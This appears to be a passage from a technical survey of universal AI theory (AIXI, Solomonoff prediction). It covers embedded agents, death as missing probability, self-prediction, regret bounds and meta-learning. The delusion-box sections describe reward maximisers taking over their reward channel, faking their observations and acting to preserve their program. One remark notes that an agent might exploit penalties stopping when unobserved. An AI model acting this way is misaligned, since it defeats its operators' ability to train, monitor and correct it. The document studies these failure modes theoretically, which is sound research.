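No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but some of these oracles are limit computable, as is Leike's weakly optimal agent. Leike and colleagues give a search procedure whose successive guesses converge to the answers of such an oracle. At stage k, it handles only the first k questions, runs the programs concerned for at most k steps, and allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k). It searches for a set of answers that passes a consistency check at this level of detail and extends the set from the previous stage. If there is none, it backtracks and revises its earlier answers.

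The procedure revises each answer only finitely often, but the user cannot tell when the last revision has happened. The number of possibilities also grows very quickly. At stage 10, each of the ten questions has 1,025 possible answer probabilities, which makes more than 10³⁰ combinations, although the search may need to examine only a few of them. Both papers say that computers can approximate their results arbitrarily closely, which is true in the limit, but neither says how long a player must compute before its answers are good enough to act on.

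A different approach is not to require a player to have a complete hypothesis about its opponent. Infra-Bayesianism, the framework behind the worst-case planner in the trap bandit, lets an agent model only part of its environment, and *fixed points in mortal population games* names it as a possible solution for that reason.

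## Environments that contain the agent

An agent with a grain of truth about its opponents can still be separate from its environment. AIXI's policy is a fixed function that the environment cannot damage or rewrite. AIXI sends out only actions and receives only observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and matter are separate. They compare it to a video game player who doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. A real system would run on a computer inside its environment, and the environment could affect that computer directly.

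### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot controlled by an approximation of AIXI could drop an anvil on its own computer. Drawing largely on Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that the robot would have no concept of what this would do to it. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes in actions and returns percepts, and the actions always come from AIXI's own formula. If the robot had learned that grit on its camera lens blurs its view, it might expect to see better after smashing the camera.

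One remedy is to reduce the agent's reward as it approaches a danger. Bensinger objects that this teaches the agent what its operators consider dangerous, so it would ignore any hazard they overlook. A small penalty near a cliff would also not deter an agent that suspects a large reward at the bottom. Worse, the agent might notice that the penalties stop when nobody is watching.

Readers of the post disagreed about how serious the problem is. One imagined an AIXI running on several synchronised machines in different places. Each time it lost a machine, it would find that it could no longer see or act there, and it could learn to protect the rest. Another said his children would have killed or maimed themselves through this kind of mistake long ago if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger replied that his own criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death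 but eventually arrived at one.

### Missing probability as death

AIXI's hypotheses do contain something like death, because its class includes environments that may stop producing percepts. After a history h and an action a, the probabilities that such an environment ν gives to all possible next percepts add up to less than 1. The missing probability is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e given h and a), summed over all percepts e.

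Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret L as the agent's chance of dying at that step, since an agent that receives no percept can take no further action. They proved that every policy has the same value in this environment as in one where the agent, instead of dying, enters hell, a permanent state with reward 0. AIXI therefore treats the end of its percepts as it treats hell, without needing an explicit idea of death.

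Bensinger remarked in the comments that a program that halts describes the end of everything, not a world that continues without AIXI. An agent that maximizes only its own rewards gives both outcomes the same value. The difference matters if its designers want its goals to cover what happens after it is gone.

The equivalence makes an agent's behaviour depend on the range chosen for its rewards, even though adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves its choices unchanged. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either die now or live forever with a reward of 0.9 per step. It chooses to live. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living gives −0.1 per step and death still gives 0, so the agent chooses death. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death when rewards are non-negative and seeks it when they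 are negative.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, and surviving can lead it to underestimate its risk of dying. Each percept is evidence against hypotheses that predicted death, so as AIXI survives, its estimate of that risk, given the actions it takes, goes to zero whatever the true risk. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to a safe environment and one that kills it with probability 1% at each step. After it survives 459 steps, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of the safe environment. If the environment is actually the dangerous one, only about one agent in a hundred lives that long, and a survivor estimates its risk at the next step as about 0.01%, a hundredth of the true risk.

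This does not necessarily make AIXI reckless about the anvil. Martin and colleagues give an example in which it continues to expect death from actions it does not take. In their words, it "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Whether it avoids the anvil depends on its prior and what it has learned from other damage.

### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether missing probability has anything to do with death. A program may stop making predictions simply because it is a bad predictor, and the halting problem makes it impossible to filter out all such programs. Similarly, if some members of a panel of weather forecasters stop forecasting, that doesn't give us reason to expect the weather to end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing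 probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying.

They propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next, and distributing it over the possible continuations in whichever way gives the lowest expected reward. The Choquet integral, which generalises expected value to probabilities that are not additive, gives this worst-case value. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is 0 forever, so the result is the same as when the missing probability is read as death.

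The two readings can differ if the lowest reward is not 0. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction first. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. On the death reading, always taking action 2 is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so the agent prefers action 1. On the ignorance reading, the worst continuation after an ending still gives a reward of 1 per step, because no lower reward exists. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

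The ignorance reading also removes the incentive for suicide. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, so the agent gains nothing by ending its percepts. Shifting all rewards by a constant no longer changes its choices. For suitable utility functions, a program can also approximate the values from below. On the death reading, this generally fails if rewards can be negative.

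Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking instead for a principled way to fill in the missing probability.

### The delusion box

Interference with the reward signal is a different kind of problem, because AIXI can represent it. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its inputs before receiving them. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to apply to its next observation, including the reward.

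An agent that maximises reward sets the box to output 1 forever. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and r its expected reward per step if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box when P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it at lower values of P. This threshold is 2/3 for r = 0.5 and about 0.91 for r = 0.9.

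The reference entry *Delusion Box* recounts Yudkowsky's earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on that channel to train it. Controlling the channel is not a failure of optimality, because the agent achieves a value of 1, the highest achievable in such an environment. A better exploration rule would be worse for the designers, because the agent would be more likely to find the box.

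Ring and Orseau compared four agents with different aims. They present their conclusions as informal arguments, with proofs only where possible.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with a delusion box | What changes if the environment can rewrite its program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward signal | Sets the reward to 1 | Acts to preserve its program |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal | Fakes those observations | Weighs the dangers of pursuing the goal against those of using the box |
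| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its inputs | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Comes to resemble an agent that only tries to survive |
| Knowledge-seeker | Knowledge of its environment | Avoids constant use, since its own output teaches it little | Explores more cautiously |

Replacing reward with a goal does not solve the problem if the agent judges success from its own observations. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any continuous utility function of its history. But a history contains only actions and percepts, and a delusion box can fake the percepts.

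### Programs that the environment can rewrite

In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment store the agent's program and read and change it, although an infinitely fast external device still runs the program. They introduce a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 for each step at which its program is unchanged. In a simplified case, the environment can only leave the reinforcement learner intact or replace it with a "simpleton" that always sets its reward to 0. An intact optimal learner always sets its reward to 1, so it receives full reward exactly while its program survives and behaves like the survival agent.

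Even the survival agent can stop exploring too soon. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. The agent eventually stops taking that action. If the action later becomes harmless or useful, the agent never finds out, for the same reason that AIXI stays out of the corridor in Orseau's theorem.

Access to the program also allows a much simpler counterexample. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, observe that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. The earlier constructions had to punish something the agent did, so two agents with the same behaviour received the same reward. Here the environment recognises the program itself, so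 the agent does worse than every other agent even though it could not have earned more by acting differently.

### Agents that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring's main proposal removes the external device as well. In their space-time embedded model, the environment runs the agent's program, just as physics runs a computer. Let pₜ be the state at step t of the part of the world that contains the agent, ρ a probability distribution over how the world develops, and u a utility between 0 and 1. The value of a history of states is

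V(p₁…pₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(pₜ given p₁…pₜ₋₁) · [γ(t) · u(p₁…pₜ) + V(p₁…pₜ)], summed over all possible states pₜ.

The best agent is the initial program p₁ with the highest value among all programs up to a given length. This definition maximizes only over p₁, whereas AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future action. The programmers choose p₁, and everything after that follows from the laws of the environment.

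For example, the agent could start as a square of cells in the Game of Life that contains a pattern called its "heart". The utility is 1 as long as the heart exists. Moving patterns from outside might destroy the heart, so a good initial program may have to detect and avoid them. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may disappear. The definition covers damage, repair, limited memory and the time the agent spends thinking, because these are all events in the environment.

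Because the model is so general, almost everything depends on ρ. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it, since it has to describe the universe we live in. The choice of ρ can also make an arbitrary program optimal, as the choice of prior can for AIXI. If 99% of ρ's weight is on a world that preserves the heart of one particular program and immediately erases every other, that program has a value of at least 0.99, however little it does. Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

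### When the agent's program changes

A less radical approach keeps AIXI's framework but lets the agent predict its own actions. The advantage is clearest when something tampers with the agent's program.

Suppose the left lever gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the right lever with probability 0.2. Pressing a switch gives a small bonus but scrambles the agent's program, so that it pulls levers at random and earns an average of 0.5 per step. AIXI plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step, so it expects to earn 0.8 per step after pressing the switch and presses it for the bonus. Operators could scramble the program once and then restore it, but AIXI might still not learn to avoid the switch, because its history would show that it had pulled the wrong lever half the time, which is not new information about the levers.

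The result changes if AIXI's history lists the actions it would have chosen instead of those the machine carried out. Either choice then leads to a reward with probability 0.5 after the switch. AIXI can learn this as an ordinary fact about the environment and avoid the switch without ever believing that it runs on a computer. But a real system could only approximate AIXI's choices, so some of its own past mistakes might look like tampering.

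### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

The most direct way to make AIXI predict its own actions is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole interaction, treated as a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail.

AIXI updates the weight of a hypothesis based only on how well the hypothesis predicted the percepts. Joint AIXI also uses how well the hypothesis predicted the actions, so an action can serve as evidence about the environment. This is also true in evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

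Wyeth and Hutter test this agent in perhaps the simplest possible environment. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and the only percept is a reward equal to the latest action. AIXI's mixture contains this copying environment with some weight w, so its total excess surprise is at most log(1/w), whatever the actions.

Joint AIXI's mixture has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, even when each reward repeats the action before it, the mixture's probability for the correct reward does not converge to 1 for some infinite sequence of actions. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards goes to zero, so its total surprise grows without limit.

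Wyeth and Hutter also prove a positive result for a normalised version, which rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols at every step so that they add up to 1. In any deterministic computable environment that never stops producing percepts, the probability this version assigns to the correct percept converges to 1 for any sequence of actions.

Together, the two theorems imply that the original mixture's predictions fall short because probability is missing. If rescaling is enough to correct them, the mixture cannot be giving much weight to the wrong reward. The missing probability must come from hypotheses that predict the latest action and then produce nothing more. Each new percept rules out the hypotheses that had just stopped, but an adversarial choice of actions can keep raising the weight of others. If the missing probability is interpreted as the probability of death,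 joint AIXI would keep treating death as a real possibility in an environment that cannot kill it.

The positive theorem gives no rate of convergence. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to environments with random outcomes, but this is an open problem. The theorem also covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so it does not guarantee that the agent explores.

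It remains unproved whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence of actions that defeats its own predictions. Wyeth and Hutter allow for the worst case because the agent's actions do not come from the distribution it uses to predict them. In the copying environment, the best policy is to take action 1 forever. Only an uncomputable sequence of actions can cause the failure, and this one is computable, so the agent's predictions would succeed if it settled on action 1. No one has proved that it does.

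Wyeth and Hutter also define a mixture that lets hypotheses link actions to percepts but weights them only by how well they predict the percepts. It gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so no sequence of actions in the copying environment can make it fail. Another solution uses a reflective oracle, which lets the agent include its own policy among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but it assumes unlimited computation, so they do not know how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

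### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has one mixture over environments and another over its own possible policies. For each available action, it calculates the expected reward if it afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts, then takes the action with the highest value. AIXI searches a tree of future choices, but Self-AIXI looks only one choice ahead and predicts the rest. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the way people plan without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

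This helps with the switch that scrambles the agent's program. Once Self-AIXI has seen itself pull levers at random after the switch, it can predict that it will do so again and declines the bonus. But it treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it would learn the effect of the switch as a peculiar habit of its own, not as something the environment does to its program.

A poor self-model can also be self-fulfilling. In Kim and Lee's two-step episodes, the best plan is to take action 1 twice, for a reward of 1. Suppose Self-AIXI has a correct model of the rules but predicts only a 10% chance that it will repeat action 1. Its expected reward for starting with action 1 is then 0.1, so it starts with action 2, which gives 0.2. It would in fact repeat action 1 after starting with it, but it never starts with it and so never learns this. Exploring at a constant rate would eventually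 correct the self-model.

The results of Catt and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour, but Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in the argument. Catt and colleagues assume that the agent's policy belongs to the class of policies the agent considers, without constructing such a class. Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle. The argument also requires the agent to behave reasonably after actions it would not take, and nobody has shown that this holds for any choice of policies and environments.

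### Agents that reason about universes

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop the assumption that agent and environment are independent. Their agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent's own behaviour together with everything else, including other agents. An agent can then learn about others by learning about itself, and vice versa.

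A universal prior gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents, because they are simpler to describe. If one agent takes 300 bits to specify, an unrelated second agent of the same complexity takes another 300, but a copy of the first may take only 10. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under their universal prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

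This changes what the agent does in a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, and 1 and 0 when only one player defects. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other player's always defects. An embedded agent may instead expect the other player to make the same choice with probability p. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.6p and defecting has one of 0.2p + (1 − p), so the agent cooperates if p is above 5/7, as it does against an exact copy, where p is 1.

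Nash equilibrium assumes that a player learns nothing about the others by changing its own strategy. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two alternatives. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given the actual similarities between the agents, while in a subjective embedded equilibrium it is optimal given what that agent believes about those similarities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. They use a reflective oracle to construct a class that includes all computable universes and gives the agents this grain of truth.

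Genewein and colleagues cite this work as addressing AIXI's inability to consider itself part of its environment or to consider other AIXI agents. In theory, it does allow agents to do both, but they need a reflective oracle. If they maximise a reward signal, they also have the same reason as AIXI to use a delusion box.

The agents' beliefs about actions they do not take can also remain wrong. Suppose the dilemma repeats and the other player always cooperates, but the agent thinks that player is more likely to be a copy of itself than an unconditional cooperator. If the agent cares only about the current round, it cooperates, because it expects defection to bring mutual defection. It then sees the other player cooperate, as both hypotheses predicted, so the odds between the hypotheses stay the same. The agent predicts every round correctly and receives 0.6 each time, although it could have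 received 1 by defecting.

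## Guarantees that arrive too late

Most theorems about universal agents concern behavior in the limit, so their guarantees may not take effect within any lifetime. An agent that acts badly for a trillion steps and perfectly afterwards is still asymptotically optimal. The guarantee for prediction seems better, because Solomonoff's theorem bounds the total error over all time.

### A limit on errors but not on their timing

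The prediction error at one step is the sum, over all possible symbols, of the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) state the theorem in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that the expected total error over all steps is at most K(μ) · ln 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment μ. If K(μ) is 1,000, the expected total is at most about 693.

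Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4 on days when both are equally likely. The squared error is 0.01 for each outcome, or 0.02 per day, so a bound of 693 on the total error would allow about 35,000 such days. The largest possible error at one step is 2, so the bound also allows the maximum error at every one of the first 346 steps.

The bound on total errors also doesn't determine when the errors occur. For example, a short program can generate a sequence of 2¹⁰⁰ zeros followed by ones forever, so the predictor makes few errors on it in total. But after so many zeros, the predictor is almost certain that the next symbol will be another zero, and it is badly wrong when the first one appears. At a billion symbols per second, that happens after about 40 trillion years.

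Chernov and colleagues write that the predictor's universality "precludes useful statements" about its accuracy at particular times. Such statements are possible for narrower classes, such as independent draws from a fixed distribution, where the error typically shrinks like 1/√n after n observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is more optimistic about the universal case. On a deterministic sequence, the predictor gives wrong symbols a probability below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps t. The treatise infers from this that convergence is fast in practice if the sequence is not too complex. However, the exceptions can include the steps that matter most, such as the switch from zeros to ones.

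Chernov and colleagues improve the bound by taking past data into account. After l observations, the expected future error is at most (K(μ given the data) + K(l)) · ln 2, plus a constant. Suppose a sequence endlessly repeats one random colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. The image takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original bound allows millions of errors. After the first image, the data contain all the information in the sequence, so the new bound drops to a constant. The new bound does not help with the 2¹⁰⁰ zeros, because they contain no information about when they will end.

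### A prior that wastes a lifetime

Changing the universal machine can add more bits to K(μ) than the agent has steps in its lifetime. For a lifetime of m steps, the indifference prior does this by adding an m-bit key to every program. In pure prediction, this makes the bound useless but leaves the predictor as good as before, because all programs become longer by the same amount and their relative weights stay the same.

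Other priors can cause many errors. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros, and the prior gives a weight of 2/3 to a sequence whose first 1 comes at step 1, 2/9 to one whose first 1 comes at step 2, 2/27 for step 3, and so on up to step 1,000. The remaining weight, 3^(−1,000), is divided among all computable sequences in the usual way. This prior is universal, but at each of the first 1,000 steps it gives a probability of at least 2/3 to a 1, so a predictor that runs for 1,000 steps is wrong at every step. The bound permits this because the weight of the true sequence corresponds to at least 1,585 bits.

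### The password environment

An agent that has to act may face a very long wait even with a good prior. Suppose the agent has to enter a password of n secret bits, with all 2ⁿ passwords equally likely. It gets a reward of 1 if every bit is correct and 0 otherwise, and a failed attempt reveals only that this password was wrong.

If the agent never repeats an attempt, the correct password is equally likely to be at any position in its list, whatever the order. The agent therefore needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 attempts on average, and repeating attempts raises that number. The average is about 524,000 for 20 bits and about 550 billion for 40 bits. No learning algorithm, prior or exploration rule can lower it. The asymptotically optimal agents will all find the password eventually, but their guarantees are the same for 20 bits as for 40.

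A passive predictor that watches someone else type the 20 bits repeatedly needs to make only about 20 errors, because each bit it sees halves the number of possibilities. A failed attempt to guess all 20 bits eliminates only one of about a million possibilities and so provides about a millionth of a bit of information.

Hutter's example of a single rewarded action among many has the same structure, and the best possible error bound that depends only on K(μ) is about 2^K(μ). But he also pointed out that this bound can become small once the agent has observed enough, because the complexity that remains given the data can then replace K(μ). If someone shows the agent 17 of the password's 20 bits, only eight passwords remain, and the agent needs 4.5 attempts on average.

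### Counting the bad steps

In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) proved a finite-time guarantee for acting. They bounded the sample complexity, which is the number of steps at which an agent's value is more than ε below the best achievable from its current history. The bound holds with high probability in every environment of a class of N environments, whose behaviour can depend on the whole history in any way.

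Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL) keeps a list of the environments that are still plausible and looks for a policy whose value differs by more than ε/4 between two of them. If it finds one, it follows that policy for a fixed number of steps, enough to cover nearly all of the remaining discounted reward, and compares the reward it receives with the values predicted by the two environments. At least one prediction must be wrong by more than ε/8. MERL removes an environment once its accumulated errors are too large to be due to chance. If there is no such policy, MERL follows the optimal policy for the first environment on the list, which is nearly optimal for all of them.

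Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of bad steps is at most proportional to

N / (ε² · (1 − γ)³),

where γ is the discount factor and ε is measured in total discounted reward, which can be as high as 1/(1 − γ). For ten environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a tenth of the maximum, this expression is 10,000. With the constants and logarithms from the proof, however, the guarantee at 95% confidence allows more than 10 trillion bad steps.

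The bound's constants may be very loose, but Lattimore and colleagues show that for some classes no algorithm can improve on the rest of the expression by more than logarithmic factors. The bound grows in proportion to N because the environments may have nothing in common, so ruling one out doesn't help rule out the others. This is true of the password environment, where N = 2ⁿ. Finite Markov decision processes have more structure, and an agent can rule out many of them at once from what it learns about one state. Applying MERL to them gives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of states, whereas the number of steps that specialised algorithms need grows at most quadratically.

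The result extends to some infinite classes. If a finite number of environments can approximate every member of the class to within ε, that number replaces N. For the class of all computable environments, no agent has a finite bound. MERL's computation time is also exponential in the horizon, even if computing each environment's probabilities takes no time.

A trapped agent counts as optimal under sample complexity, as it does under asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some classes, an agent therefore minimises its number of bad steps by entering a trap immediately.

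### Powerful computable predictors are complex

Any agent we can build must also be computable. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a simple computable predictor could learn a wide range of sequences. He counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making errors on it.

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that ends in zeros, however complex the beginning. But for every computable predictor there is a sequence that it never gets right. To generate this sequence, a program runs the predictor at each step and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is about as simple as the predictor.

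It follows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also showed that about n bits are enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that generate infinite sequences. The predictor stores h, which takes about n bits. At step k, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced k symbols, then predicts using one that agrees with the data so far. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that generate infinite sequences can produce k symbols, and the data rule out any that generate a different sequence from the one being predicted.

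Meeting the requirement takes little memory. A one-megabyte program has about eight million bits, so the theorem does not prevent it from learning every sequence up to about that complexity. The obstacle is computation time, which Legg deliberately leaves unlimited. Even for n = 1,000, his predictor would have to run more than 10³⁰⁰ programs. He also found that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving that particular predictors are this powerful.

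### How far AIXI is from being computable

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar adversary to prove that AIXI is uncomputable for every universal machine. If AIXI were computable, its environment class would include one that gives a reward of 0 until the agent does something AIXI would not do, and 1 at every step after that. As in Orseau's proof, AIXI's estimate of its own value would fall towards 0, but deviating would always be worth at least this environment's prior weight. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

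A program can approach some uncomputable functions, called limit computable, through successive guesses. Approaching harder ones requires a device that solves the halting problem. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise it cannot guide practical research.

AIXI fails this test for two reasons. First, the agent may have to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value, which no finite calculation can settle. Second, Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon counts only rewards in futures that never end. Under that definition, an action that gives a reward of 0.01 once and then 0 forever has a higher value than one that gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by counting every reward and accepting a policy within ε of the best.

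| Agent with an infinite horizon | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward | At most one level harder than limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI, counting only futures that never end | At most two levels harder | Not limit computable for some machines |

Even the improved version of AIXI learns about its environment only in the limit, and a computer can find each of its actions only in the limit. Genewein and colleagues call uncomputability "the big crux" and note that it also affects the intelligence measure that AIXI maximises.

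### A guarantee that holds at every step

One guarantee needs neither infinite time nor a true hypothesis. A predictor's log loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to x. The inequality behind Solomonoff's theorem holds for every sequence x and every member ν of the mixture ξ, whether or not ν is true:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x).

Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

log loss of ξ ≤ log loss of ν + log₂(1/w(ν)).

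A mixture's regret relative to one of its members is the amount by which its log loss exceeds that member's. The regret is at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the member's initial weight. This bound holds for every sequence of every length, with no assumption about where the data come from. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to 1,024 weather forecasters, none of whom is right about the climate. If the best of them has a log loss of 600 bits after 1,000 days, the mixture's is at most 610. Nobody has to know in advance which forecaster will be best, and a computer can run the mixture if it can run the forecasters.

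If the class contains the true environment μ, the expected excess over μ is at most K(μ) bits under the usual universal weights. Solomonoff's bound follows because the expected squared error is at most this excess in nats, and converting from bits to nats gives the factor ln 2.

The bound holds from the first day but can be weak early on. Over 10 days, an excess of 10 bits is as large as the entire loss of a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1/2 every day. The guarantee is also relative to the forecasters, so if they are all poor, the mixture may be too.

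### Why it does not protect actions

All the forecasters see the same weather, but a rival policy would have produced different data. The inequality therefore does not limit the reward an agent loses by not taking other actions. Hutter considered whether methods for combining expert predictions could be extended to active agents, and in 2003 he expected that they could not.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) show in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that the usual definition of regret ignores how the adversary would have responded to different actions. It compares the player's loss at each step with the loss from another action, but assumes the adversary had still responded to the player's original actions. They define policy regret, which compares the player with a rival that had followed its own sequence of actions from the start.

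Their proof resembles the heaven and hell example. The adversary picks an action that the player has some probability p of taking first. If the player takes it, every later loss is 1, and otherwise 0. The player's later actions don't affect these losses, so the usual regret is zero. But a rival that started with another action would have lost nothing, so policy regret grows in proportion to p times the number of rounds. With two actions, the adversary can always pick one for which p is at least 1/2.

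Arora and colleagues recover a guarantee if the adversary remembers only a fixed number of past actions. The player repeats each action for a block of rounds and learns only from the block's average loss. As the blocks get longer, actions from earlier blocks affect a negligible share of the rounds in each block. With a fixed number of levers, policy regret then grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds, which is about 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. The memory limit rules out permanent traps, much as ergodicity does.

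*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that low regret in the usual sense can even require high policy regret, and vice versa. An example is the earlier prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, which copies the player's last move. A player who always defects gets 0.2 per round after the first. With tit for tat's moves held fixed, cooperating would have earned even less, so the player has no usual regret. But always cooperating would have earned 0.6, so the policy regret is about 0.4 per round. A player who always cooperates has no policy regret, but its usual regret is 0.4 per round, because defecting would have earned 1 with tit for tat's moves held fixed.

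### When no hypothesis is true

In prediction, the log-loss guarantee remains useful when the true distribution is outside the hypothesis class. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) compares a learner with the best hypothesis in its class when the data come from a wider set of distributions. For independent draws, and under fairly mild conditions, the lowest worst-case regret any learner can achieve depends mainly on the hypothesis class and hardly at all on the wider set.

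One of their examples is a biased coin. The hypotheses allow a probability of heads between 0.25 and 0.75, but the true probability can be anything from 0 to 1. For the thousandth toss, the worst-case expected regret is 0.9816/2,000, measured in natural logarithms. That is only about 0.2% more than the 0.9798/2,000 for a true probability guaranteed to be between 0.25 and 0.75.

The learner can still be far from the truth. If the coin lands heads 95% of the time, the learner's best hypothesis is 75%, and using it adds about 0.21 bits of loss per toss compared with knowing the true probability. This is nearly 300 times the worst-case regret on the thousandth toss, and more data will not reduce it.

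The result also has exceptions. Vituri and Feder describe an infinite-dimensional problem in which regret grows like log n for the original class but like (log n)² for a slightly enlarged one. Their upper bound depends on the enlarged class, so in this problem it doesn't show that the regret from using a false class is small.

Low log loss is even less reassuring if the agent uses its predictions to choose actions. Suppose the left lever gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the right lever with probability 0.5. The agent also receives camera images, and it has two models with equal prior weights, both wrong about the images. The first model is right about the levers. The second predicts the images better by 5 bits per step but gives the left lever a reward probability of 0.2. When the agent pulls the left lever, the second model's reward predictions are worse by an average of 1.2 bits,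 so overall it predicts better by 3.8 bits per step. After 100 pulls of the left lever, the odds in its favour are typically about 2³⁸⁰ to 1, and the agent switches to the right lever. It makes this mistake even though the mixture's total log loss is never more than 1 bit above that of the model that predicts better.

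## Networks trained to approximate Bayesian learners

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI, but ordinary training pushes a neural network towards a Bayesian mixture of the same form. The network needs a memory so that its predictions can depend on everything it has seen in the current sequence. Engineers train it on sequences from many tasks and score its predictions by log loss, the measure on which the guarantee that holds at every step is based. Researchers call this memory-based meta-learning because during training the network learns how to learn.

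### Why log loss leads to the mixture

Suppose each training sequence comes from a task ν, drawn with probability w(ν). A sequence x then turns up with probability ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all tasks, so the training data as a whole follow the mixture. If a network gives x the probability ρ(x), its expected loss is

expected value of −log₂ ρ(x) = H(ξ) + D(ξ, ρ).

H(ξ) is the mixture's own loss. D(ξ, ρ), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the expected value of log₂(ξ(x)/ρ(x)). It is never negative and is zero only if ρ agrees with ξ on every sequence. Training can change only D, so a network with the lowest possible loss computes the Bayesian mixture.

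For example, suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and the other half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Among sequences that begin with heads, 80% come from the first coin, so the next toss is heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A network that learns this frequency has applied Bayes' rule without representing either coin. Its weights stay fixed after training, and only its memory changes as it sees more tosses.

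The best possible result of training for reward is likewise a Bayes-optimal policy for the training distribution, because a policy's average value over the tasks is its value under the mixture. Such a policy explores as little as the Bayesian agent does. In the lever example with a discount factor of 0.9, if environment A makes up fewer than one in eleven training tasks, the perfectly trained agent never pulls the left lever.

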